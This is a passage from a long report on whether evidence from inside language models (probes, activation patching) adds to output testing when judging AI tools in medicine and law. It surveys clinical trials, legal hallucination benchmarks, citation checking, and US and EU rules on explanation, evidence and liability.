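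How much could evidence from inside GPT-4o have added in Nairobi? The experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. They considered 42 of the resulting pieces of advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. But they judged that clinicians had been wrong in 716 cases about how far to follow the advice. Even a perfect detector of bad advice would have dealt with the 42, while most of the lost benefit seems to have come from clinicians setting aside good advice. (The review covered only red alerts, so it missed any case in which the tool showed green and overlooked a serious problem. A probe might be more useful there.)

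Penda had run into the same difficulty in the earlier study. During the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts left the problem unresolved almost as often as clinicians who couldn't. The clinics responded by coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their peers. Penda had already rewritten the prompt so that the alerts matched what its clinics could do, and engineers had cut the average response time to under three seconds. All of this work took place outside the model. Lack of access can't fully explain why nobody reported on the model's internals, since OpenAI could have recorded GPT-4o's activations. Korom and colleagues set out to measure errors, use of the tool and patients' recovery, none of which requires recording activations.

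### Whether doctors need to know how a model works

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors have never insisted on knowing how their treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although it is still uncertain how it works. Good evidence that patients benefit was enough. If the same standard applies to software, a hospital should ask for careful trials and treat an explanation of how the software works as a bonus.

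Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued more narrowly in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) that existing explanation methods can't justify a decision about an individual patient. A heat map over a chest X-ray, for instance, may highlight part of the lung without showing how the model used it, so the doctor has to guess whether that use was sound. They recommended thorough validation instead, including on patients from other institutions.

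Ghassemi and colleagues mainly criticized post-hoc explanation, and Orgad and colleagues largely accept the criticism. Orgad and colleagues write that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, not which pixels activate. They treat this as a problem for interpretability researchers to solve, whereas Ghassemi and colleagues warned against requiring explainability for clinical use. The objection also applies partly to mechanistic findings, because a finding about how a model treats women on average would not show whether it treated a particular woman wrongly.

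Unlike aspirin, a language model changes, which weakens the comparison with drugs. Agweyu and colleagues tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and by the time their results appeared, OpenAI had released several stronger models. They describe their findings as a benchmark for a moment in time, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. Penda had also designed AI Consult so that it could swap in another model. After each swap, the trial's results become a less reliable guide, and nobody can run a new trial every few months. This would be a reason to rely on knowledge of mechanisms instead if that knowledge carried over from one model to the next, but at present it often doesn't.

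A better argument for mechanism is that it helps with patients who differ from those in the trial. A doctor who knows that the kidneys clear a certain drug can lower the dose for someone with kidney failure, even if the trial excluded such people. Only 136 patients in the Nairobi trial, 1.5% of those analysed, were over 55. At a failure rate of about 2%, one would expect around three failures among them, far too few to show whether the tool helps or harms older people. The trial also took place in a single private network of urban clinics and left out patients who needed emergency care. If a hospital with mostly elderly patients knew how GPT-4o used a patient's age when suggesting a diagnosis, it could predict where the model's advice might go wrong.

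Rare harms raise the same problem. The reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which detecting a modest difference in such events took more than 100,000 patients, and they chose not to extend the trial. For harms this rare, a hospital will usually lack good outcome data when deciding whether to use a tool, so other kinds of evidence would help.

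The hospital could also test the model without looking inside it, by changing each patient's age to 75 in 1,000 old records and seeing how the advice changes. This test is inexpensive and works on closed models. Neither it nor a probe would show whether the new advice suits a 75-year-old. A study of the model's internals would be worth the trouble only if it found something that editing the records does not.

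### Patient gender and race inside a model

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) applied mechanistic interpretability to language models for health care, which to their knowledge no one had done before. Other researchers had already found, from outputs alone, that GPT-4 exaggerates the links between diseases and groups of people. When asked for examples of patients with rheumatoid arthritis, it made 97% of them women, compared with about 66% in reality.

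GPT-4 is closed, so Ahsan and colleagues studied an open model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, which behaved similarly. When they asked it to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, 94% were women, compared with about 76% of actual patients in the United States. They then used activation patching, which replaces some of the activations a model computes for one text with activations from another. They saved the model's activations at the word "Male" in the sentence "The patient is Male". While the model processed a request for a patient with multiple sclerosis, they inserted the saved activations at the end of the disease's name, one layer at a time.

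To see which layer mattered, they calculated a rewrite score:

(p* − p) / (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the model gives "Male" as the patient's gender without the patch, and p* is the probability with it. If a patch raised this probability from 0.06 to 0.53, the score would be 0.47/0.94 = 0.5, or half the largest possible increase. The effect was concentrated at layer 18, in the middle of the network. Patching that layer changed little until the researchers doubled the inserted activations, after which every patient the model invented was male. The text remained about as fluent as before.

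Activations from the words "prostate cancer" had the same effect, even outside medicine. When the researchers inserted them into sentences about nurses and secretaries, the pronoun changed from "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 cases. The model evidently uses much the same internal representation of maleness in different contexts. Race was harder to locate because it involved several layers and words, and the patches changed it less reliably.

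Ahsan and colleagues then tried tasks closer to clinical work. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, removed every sign of the patient's gender, and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. It answered yes an average of 3.5 percentage points more often with the "female" patch than with the "male" patch, and 8.25 points more often with a "Black" patch than with a "white" one. They also asked for ranked lists of possible diagnoses. The correct diagnosis moved slightly up or down the list depending on the patient's gender and race, but they used only one case for each comparison.

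Ahsan and colleagues also tried the obvious alternative to patching, which is to write the patient's gender or race in the prompt and compare the answers. Stating the gender produced a gap of 3.6 points, almost the same as patching. Stating the race produced a gap of 4.3 points, about half the gap from patching. That difference may well be noise, because the patching result for race varied by 5.8 points either way across four wordings of the question. It could also mean that patching exposes a bias that is masked when the prompt mentions race openly, which the researchers had reason to suspect from earlier work. Editing the prompt revealed the direction of the bias for both gender and race.

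Neither method can show whether the model was wrong. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so a somewhat higher estimate for women might be reasonable, or it might repeat doctors' overdiagnosis. Someone with clinical knowledge has to decide which before a hospital can know whether anything needs correcting.

Ahsan and colleagues report no hospital or vendor that acted on their findings, and they mention reducing bias only as a possible use. A hospital would have had trouble acting on them. The experiments concerned one small research model, and Ahsan and colleagues warn that other models may represent patients differently. They also note that Epic, a major vendor of health-record software, had built GPT-4 into its product, and Epic's customers can't patch GPT-4's activations. Byron Wallace, the last-listed author, later co-wrote the paper by Orgad and colleagues, which argues that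 people outside the field rarely adopt such methods when simpler ones exist. A hospital worried about this bias could more simply change "Mrs" to "Mr" in its own records and run the model on them again.

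## Tests of legal research tools and checks by lawyers

A lawyer can check a language model's work more directly than a doctor can, because a brief has to cite the earlier court decisions it relies on, and each citation gives the decision's location. For example, "Cinel v. Connick, 15 F.3d 1338" refers to volume 15, page 1338 of a series of federal decisions. A careful lawyer who gets a draft from a language model looks up each citation, confirms that the case exists, and reads enough of it to see whether it supports the point. Professional rules hold the lawyer responsible for the result, whatever tool produced the draft.

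### Looking up a citation

Lawyers routinely check AI output one document at a time, a form of input-output testing that works on any model. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, matches common mistakes to the checks that catch them. Lawyers can catch an invented case with a database lookup, and Free Law Project, the US non-profit that published the guide, offers a lookup covering more than 18 million citations. They need to read carefully to catch a real case cited for a point it doesn't support. To catch outdated law, they can use a citator, a service that tracks whether later courts have overturned a decision. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case will notice an argument that hurts the client.

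Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested whether language models could do this checking. They took 1,000 passages from briefs filed before 2022, inserted errors into half of them, and added 300 statements by language models of what a case had decided. An agent built on GPT-5 then searched legal databases and the web for each citation. It caught every non-existent case and 97.1% of the citations that paired a real address with the wrong case name, according to the team's summary, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

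A probe that estimates the probability that a case is invented would add little, because the lawyer would still have to look the case up. The lookup shows directly whether the case exists and works just as well on closed models, so lawyers have a good reason to ignore evidence from a model's internals when checking for invented cases.

The agent did less well on errors that require reading. It caught 84.0% of the passages that misstated what a court had decided, and only 18.2% of wrong page references, because free databases often lack the official page numbers. It also raised many false alarms. Its recall R (the share of errors it caught) was 0.828 and its F1 score F was 0.605, from which one can work out the share of its flags that were correct:

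F · R / (2R − F) = 0.605 × 0.828 / (1.656 − 0.605) ≈ 0.48

About half of the flags were false alarms in a test where roughly a quarter of the citations contained an error. Ordinary briefs presumably contain fewer errors, so a larger share of flags would be false alarms.

### The Stanford test of 2024 products

Companies that sell legal research tools had promised to prevent most hallucinations. Their tools retrieve real legal documents and give them to the language model along with the question. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content.

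*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested these promises. The team, mostly at Stanford, wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running them. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from bar exam preparation. Seventy had answers that depended on the place or date, for instance because a court had overturned a precedent. Thirty asked for simple facts about a case, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers pasted in each question by hand because LexisNexis's terms forbade automated queries. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool and granted it only after the team had released its first results.

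The team counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. This is stricter than checking that every link leads to a real document. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it offered a real decision with a working citation, but someone else had written the decision.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
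|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, had a low hallucination rate mainly because it so often gave incomplete answers, a category that covers refusals and correct answers without sources. Nearly half of its other answers were hallucinated. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 working without a database. But the two Thomson Reuters tools answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and their answers were not significantly more trustworthy.

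A journal published the study in 2025, but the answers date from March to May 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the team tested the old one. The figures therefore describe products that lawyers no longer use in that form. Magesh and colleagues also made their questions difficult on purpose, so the figures overstate the everyday error rate if lawyers' usual questions are easier. Grading the answers required legal judgement, and when a fourth evaluator independently labelled 48 of them, the labels matched the original ones 85.4% of the time.

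### Errors that survive the check

Many of the wrong answers cited real cases. Westlaw's tool, for example, reported that a federal policy on "fleeting expletives" in broadcasts was arbitrary, when the Supreme Court had decided the opposite. A lawyer would find this error only by reading the case closely. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa (2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed invented quotation marks from a brief but left the false legal claims in place.

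Some errors come with no citation for a lawyer to check. In one answer, Westlaw's tool stated an exception to a legal rule without citing anything. The wording came from a Missouri decision that a higher court had since overruled. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool hid citations to overruled cases but kept the statements based on them, which would make the least reliable claims the hardest to check.

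Omissions are even harder to catch. Suppose a draft cites three real decisions and summarises them correctly, but leaves out a fourth in which the same court ruled the other way. Checking the three cited decisions would reveal no errors. To find the fourth, the lawyer has to repeat the research that the tool was supposed to spare them.

Internal evidence could help explain some of these errors. Magesh and colleagues looked for causes by comparing each answer with the list of documents the tool had retrieved. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI and 20% of those from Westlaw's tool, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61%. In one case, Lexis+ AI answered a question about bankruptcy deadlines by discussing tax court. From outside, the team could not tell whether the model had ignored a key passage or never received it. The full prompt would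 show which had happened, as with the support assistant's 90-day answer, but not why a model misreads the right passage, as Westlaw's tool often seems to have done.

The usefulness of internal evidence about the missing fourth decision depends on why the tool omitted it. If the tool retrieved the decision but the model left it out of its answer, the activations might contain some trace of it. If the decision was in neither the retrieved documents nor the model's training data, the model contains no trace of it, and only a better search can fix the omission.

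### The Vals reports and a newer benchmark

Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, has run the best-known tests since then. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* describes Vals's first legal report, from February 2025, which compared five legal tools with a control group of lawyers on seven tasks. Vals produced the report with Legaltech Hub, and the legal services company Cognia Law supplied the lawyers. Law firms and the vendors helped develop the method, according to an announcement by LegalTechTalk, but it is less clear who paid for the work.

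The first report left out legal research, which Vals covered in October 2025. Three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT answered 200 questions about US law, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Lawyers answered the same questions. LawNext (2025) reported that all four products beat the lawyers and scored within four points of one another. In its own press release, Alexi reported 80% accuracy for its product and 71% for the lawyers. Mondaq noted that the legal products scored six points higher than ChatGPT on whether valid sources supported the answer.

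With 200 questions, a four-point difference between products could easily be chance. The nine-point lead over the lawyers is less likely to be, and it shows that a lawyer's own research is an imperfect standard. The results can't show whether the products from the Stanford test have improved, because Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis chose not to take part. vLex, another large provider, withdrew before publication. Because vendors can decline or withdraw, the published scores probably make the field look better than it is.

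More recent tests cover whole pieces of legal work. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, created a benchmark of such tasks, and Vals AI runs it on a private set of 120. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) ranks Gemini 4 Argon first as of November 19, 2026. The model's work met 96.3% of the individual criteria, but it completed only 27.1% of the tasks, because completing a task requires meeting every criterion. For example, a model that met each of a task's 35 criteria independently with a probability of 0.963 would meet them all with a probability of 0.963³⁵, or about 0.27. A firm using such a model would get nearly correct drafts, but would still have to find the errors in most of them.

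Two LLM judges do the grading. Harvey recommends that law firms use the results to decide which work they can delegate to agents and where people should stay closely involved.

### How often people skip the check

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, typically fake citations. The list had 1,598 cases on June 9, 2026 (Law Gazette, 2026), and 2,184 on October 10, including 1,492 in the United States (Vaquill, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. In most of these cases, trying to open the cited decision before filing would have revealed the problem.

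The count is a rough minimum for how often people skip the check and get caught. It can't be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain text from a language model. The list leaves out fake citations that neither the judge nor the opponent notices, and an omitted precedent is much less likely to appear on it than an invented case. The 586 cases added between June and October could reflect wider use of AI, more suspicious judges or more thorough collection of cases.

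A fake citation also doesn't prove that a language model wrote it. On December 4, 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a brief whose author denied using generative AI for that section. The court did not establish where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a different tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, listed the matter as an AI incident anyway. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed, and calls this a judgement call.

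Lawyers may still need to check citations as models improve. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting prompts to eight successive default models from the free version of ChatGPT. The share of citations that were invented or mismatched fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with an early GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. At 6.57%, a document with ten citations has about an even chance of containing at least one bad one, if the errors are independent. The figures don't cover the newer models that have since replaced GPT-5.1.

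When people skip their own checks, a provider could run the database lookup automatically before showing the answer. A probe could also warn these people, but the lookup would be more reliable.

### Interpretability research on legal tasks

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) is the study closest to the problem of fake citations. A third of its 900 questions were about US federal case law, and the rest were about science and medicine. Naboulsi collected 4,587 citations produced by the open model Tülu-3-8B, about half of them fake, and trained a probe on the model's activations at the words of each citation to tell fake citations from real ones. The probe reached an AUC of 0.886 on citations from questions left out of its training. A probe for question difficulty scored only 0.522, which suggests that the first probe wasn't merely detecting difficult questions.

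A probe that Naboulsi trained on general true and false statements scored 0.947 on statements of that kind but 0.434 on citations, no better than guessing. A legal vendor therefore couldn't rely on a general "truth probe" to detect fake cases. The evidence for the successful probe is also limited, because the result pools law with the other two subjects and comes from a compressed version of one small model.

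More importantly, the probe learned to detect citations to works that don't exist, the one error that a lookup already catches. Naboulsi had planned to include real works cited for claims they don't support, but the data contained no examples with that label. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes for unsupported content are closer to what lawyers need, though the researchers don't claim that the probes work in law.

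Naboulsi's most practical finding is that, in models trained to follow instructions, asking for citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fake citation from 34% to 74%. The effect appeared in all three subjects, including law. A lawyer can act on this without access to the model's activations, by asking for citations only when the model can search for them.

Legal citations have several parts, and each can be wrong separately. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) used probes to detect invented authors, titles, years and other details in academic references. The probes achieved AUCs between 0.812 and 0.922, but a probe trained on one part scored only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. If the same is true of case names and page numbers, a legal tool would need a separate probe for each.

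Obeso and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names and dates as a model writes, and their training data included prompts about landmark court cases. In one example of legal text, their probe flagged the invented detail that something had happened "at his residence in San Diego", which a citation lookup would have missed. Flagging such details is a more promising use of probes than detecting fake cases, because long legal documents contain many facts that have no citation to look up. A single example doesn't show how well this would work in practice.

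Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, looked for the neurons that models use to answer legal questions. They gave each neuron a score:

A = h · ∂P/∂h

Here h is the neuron's activation and P is the probability of the target answer. The score estimates how much that probability would fall if the neuron were set to zero. The researchers then switched off the top 0.5% of neurons in seven open models and repeated multiple-choice tests from China, the United States and Switzerland. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the US test fell from 70.8% to 0.2%, but it was 71.0% when they switched off the same number of random neurons instead.

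A fall to 0.2% is suspiciously large, because a model that had lost its legal knowledge but still picked an option would sometimes be right by luck. This model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Switching off random neurons also raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the same test from 20.0% to 46.6%, which suggests that the scores depend on more than legal ability. Onami and colleagues then set aside the neurons that mattered for all seven of their tasks, which included mathematics and translation. Switching off the remaining neurons for a task harmed only that task. This is better evidence of neurons specific to legal tasks, but it doesn't show what those neurons compute, and a lawyer couldn't use it to find a mistake in a brief.

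These four studies came from a search of arXiv, an online archive of research papers, for work since 2025 on the interpretability of legal reasoning. The search found little, which agrees with Onami and colleagues' remark that very little interpretability research has looked at reasoning outside mathematics. None of the studies describes a legal product that uses its method. The search didn't cover vendors' technical documents, so it could have missed companies that use probes.

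Harvey would be a natural candidate for using interpretability. It has trained its own legal model, starting from an existing model called Kimi K3, and says it graded the model during training on the legal work it produced. Anyone who trains a model this way can also record its activations, so if Harvey chose to rely on outputs alone, a lack of access would not explain that choice.

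## What regulators, courts and professional bodies ask to see

A vendor that can record a model's activations may have little reason to do so unless a regulator, a court or a customer wants the results. The main US and EU rules on AI in medicine and law call for test results, descriptions of training data, and reasons that a doctor, a judge or an affected person can follow. Most of these rules also allow evidence from inside the model, such as recorded activations, but they don't require it.

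### A doctor's review of the basis

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps doctors make decisions. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts such software from device regulation if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from ordinary medical information, and it must support a professional's judgement without replacing it. The professional must also be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on the software. The exemption gives vendors a strong reason to meet this last condition.

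The FDA's January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, describes how vendors can let doctors review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA recommends that vendors name the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and explain in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, including the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies. The software should also show the patient information relevant to each recommendation and point out missing or unexpected data. None of this requires evidence about the model's internal workings, although vendors may use other approaches if doctors can still review the basis.

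One of the FDA's examples is software that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease. It cites the practice guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's details match the criteria for each treatment, and indicates whether any expected information was missing. A doctor can check this without knowing how the software works internally. A vendor could build something similar with a language model that retrieves the guideline and displays the relevant passage beside the patient's test results.

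The FDA comes closest to asking about internals when it writes that doctors benefit from understanding "how the logic was applied for the patient". Its examples are matching a patient to a guideline and comparing a patient with a reference database. A language model doesn't follow explicit logic of this kind, and a rationale it writes may not describe what it did. The FDA doesn't say whether such a rationale would be enough. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington lists AI among the topics missing from the guidance.

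A circuit diagram would probably not help a vendor here, because the FDA wants information that the intended user can understand, with the details that matter most to the decision first. A probe might be more useful, because the FDA also wants software to report what is unknown about a patient, and a probe-based warning that the notes don't seem to support "leg ultrasound negative" could arguably do that. This is an inference from the guidance, not the FDA's stated position.

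The FDA treats software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device, partly because a doctor would have too little time to review the basis for the alarm. Even a perfect explanation of the model's internals wouldn't solve this, because it wouldn't give the doctor more time. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which gets worse under time pressure. The clinicians in Nairobi more often made the opposite mistake and set aside good advice.

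### Labels on health-record software

A second set of US rules covers software that holds patients' records. Hospitals rely on federal certification of this software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give its users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how its developer will monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists out-of-scope uses and whether the tool uses particular demographic data.

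These labels, often called model cards, describe a tool but not its internal workings. A hospital could learn from one that a tool takes a patient's race as an input, but not how the model represents race or how that representation affects its answers. Ahsan and colleagues investigated those questions by patching activations.

A new rule, HTI-5, removes even these labels, along with developers' duty to apply risk management to the tools. The government published the text of the rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on October 28, 2026. Most of it takes effect on December 27 and the rest on January 1, 2027, so the old requirement formally still applies in early December. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that officials scaled back their original plans. They had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification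 criteria but removed 14. However, they kept the plan to remove model cards, as Pennic (2026) notes in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

When officials proposed in December 2025 to drop the labels, they cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The first reason resembles Orgad and colleagues' test for interpretability, which is whether the information changes anyone's decision. If officials doubt that hospitals benefit from a plain-language description of training data, they are unlikely to require evidence that takes more expertise to read. However, the requirement had been in effect for less than a year, so they had little time to judge whether the labels were useful.

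### Lawyers' duties and AI evidence in court

The American Bar Association writes model rules of conduct that most US states have adapted. Its Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) applies those rules to generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, but they don't have to be experts in the technology. They also have to protect clients' confidential information, supervise how colleagues use the tool, and correct any false statement to a court. How much of the output they must check depends on the tool and the task.

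The ABA gives the example of a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate, the lawyer need not read every remaining contract in full. This is input-output testing on a sample. By the rule of three, a lawyer who found no errors in 60 summaries could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 5%, which would still allow 50 bad summaries in 1,000. A probe might help the lawyer choose which other contracts to read, but the duty the ABA describes doesn't require one.

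Federal judges have come closer to requiring an account of how a model works, though only for evidence at trial. When an expert witness relies on an AI tool, Rule 702 already requires the expert's methods to be reliable. But no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty, as the law professor Jeffrey Bellin notes in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would close this gap by applying the standards for experts to AI output that a party presents without an expert. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the example of a malpractice case in which a party offers an AI diagnostic report finding that a physician missed a diagnosis.

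The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the proposal in May. Under the new draft, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. The committee lists a "lack of interpretability" among the problems with AI evidence. It advises judges that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, they should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable.

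The committee would let an expert address this without mechanistic interpretability, by describing how the developer trained the system and showing, for instance through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. Under the draft, evidence about the system's internals would be welcome, but good output tests could take its place. The committee also wants judges to consider whether the test conditions were similar enough to the circumstances of the case.

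Proposed FRE 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee decided not to release the revised draft for public comment yet. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes a symposium planned for October 2026 on whether the rule was necessary. The ABA considers it redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

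### Explaining a decision without explaining the model

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit duties to explain. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", any features that help to explain the output. A provider could use a probe or a sparse autoencoder to do this, but Article 13 doesn't require either.

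Article 86 lets a person harmed by a decision ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and is based on the output of a system from the Act's list of high-risk uses. That list includes systems that help judges research and apply the law, and systems that assess people for health insurance, but generally not a law firm's drafting assistant. Diagnostic software usually comes under separate medical device laws, so Article 86 would not normally help a patient find out why such software suggested a diagnosis.

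The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, also postponed these duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the same high-risk classification, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

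A health insurer might use a language model to summarise applicants' medical records and propose a price. If an applicant objected to a high price, the insurer could explain what the model did, say that an employee approved the price, and give the main reasons for it, such as two hospital stays in 2025. It could also delete the stays from the record, run the model again, and report that the price would have been a third lower without them. The applicant could then dispute the facts or the insurer's policy without anyone having examined the model's activations.

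The EU's Court of Justice has approved of explanations like this under the older General Data Protection Regulation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer had a right to learn which personal data the check had used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step of the computation would not satisfy this right, because the customer couldn't understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result. By that standard, a full account of a model's circuits would be a worse explanation than the insurer's answer about the hospital stays.

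An explanation can satisfy the applicant and still be incomplete. The insurer's model might also have raised the price because she was a woman, and deleting the hospital stays would not reveal that. The insurer could detect it by changing the recorded gender and running the model again, but only if it thought to try. Evidence from inside the model could help check whether the stated reasons were the real ones. Article 86 gives the applicant a right to the explanation but prescribes no method for verifying it.

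Article 74 of the AI Act lets regulators demand a high-risk system's source code if they need it to judge whether the system complies, but only after they have exhausted tests and documents or found them insufficient. They would learn little about a language model from its source code, because its behaviour depends mostly on its weights.

### Song lyrics and photographs in a model's weights

In November 2025, two European courts had to decide what a model contains, because copyright law restricts making and distributing copies. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the German music-rights society GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine well-known songs. OpenAI replied that its models don't store particular training texts, and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce. On November 11, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA.

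The court relied mainly on outputs. Simple prompts had made the chatbot reproduce large parts of the lyrics, which were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The parties agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data, and the court also referred to research showing that models can memorise such data. It concluded that the weights contained copies of the lyrics, even though the model held them only as probabilities, since anyone could retrieve them with a simple prompt. The judgment was open to appeal, and OpenAI said it disagreed.

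A week earlier, on November 4, the High Court in London had reached a different conclusion about Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty had dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that any training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It had also dropped its claim about the model's outputs. The court still had to decide whether the weights themselves were an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

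The judge had expert evidence on how such models learn, and Getty accepted that the weights did not store its photographs. Getty argued that the weights were still an infringing copy because making the model had involved copying the photographs. The judge disagreed, holding that something that has never contained a copy can't be an infringing copy. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

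The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. GEMA proved its case in Munich by getting the model to output the lyrics, from which the court inferred that they were in the weights. In London, the parties agreed on what the weights contained and disputed what the law meant, so neither court needed probes or circuit analysis.

It would be much harder to prove that a model doesn't contain a song than to prove that it does. Output testing alone can't show this, because even if 1,000 prompts fail to produce the song, the next one might succeed. Evidence from inside the model could in principle settle the question, but the developer would need a reliable way to search billions of weights for one text, which researchers don't yet have.

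### Who pays for an error

Doctors, like lawyers, carry much of the responsibility for errors in the tools they use. In a US malpractice case, the usual question is whether the doctor met the standard of care, and a doctor who follows bad advice from software can still fall short of it. The FDA's fourth condition fits this arrangement because it lets a vendor avoid device regulation by leaving the decision to the doctor. This probably also weakens the vendor's incentive to investigate why its model makes mistakes, though the FDA does not say so.

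Developers face more pressure in the EU. A new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. A developer can generally defend itself by showing that the most advanced scientific knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect, regardless of what the developer itself knew. A developer that never tried a published interpretability method might therefore lose this defence if the method could have exposed the flaw. No court has yet tested that argument under the new directive.

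Knowing about a flaw can create duties for a deployer. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk will have to stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. In US negligence cases, a plaintiff has a stronger claim if the defendant knew of a danger and did nothing, which can also lead to punitive damages.

A probe could therefore increase a clinic's legal exposure, although this is inferred from general principles, not from a case about probes. In the earlier hypothetical example, about nine in ten of the probe's flags on the clinic's summaries were false alarms, so doctors might reasonably stop reading them. But if one of those flags correctly identified an invented scan and a patient was harmed, the patient's lawyer could show that the clinic's own system had given a warning. Without a probe, there would be no such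 record. A clinic's lawyers might well advise against installing one unless the clinic had enough staff to follow up the flags.

But the same reasoning applies to output tests. When an LLM judge marks a summary as unsupported, the record is just as awkward for the deployer, yet many software teams use LLM judges. Fear of liability could make deployers wary of any monitoring they can't act on, but it doesn't explain why they would choose output tests over internal ones.

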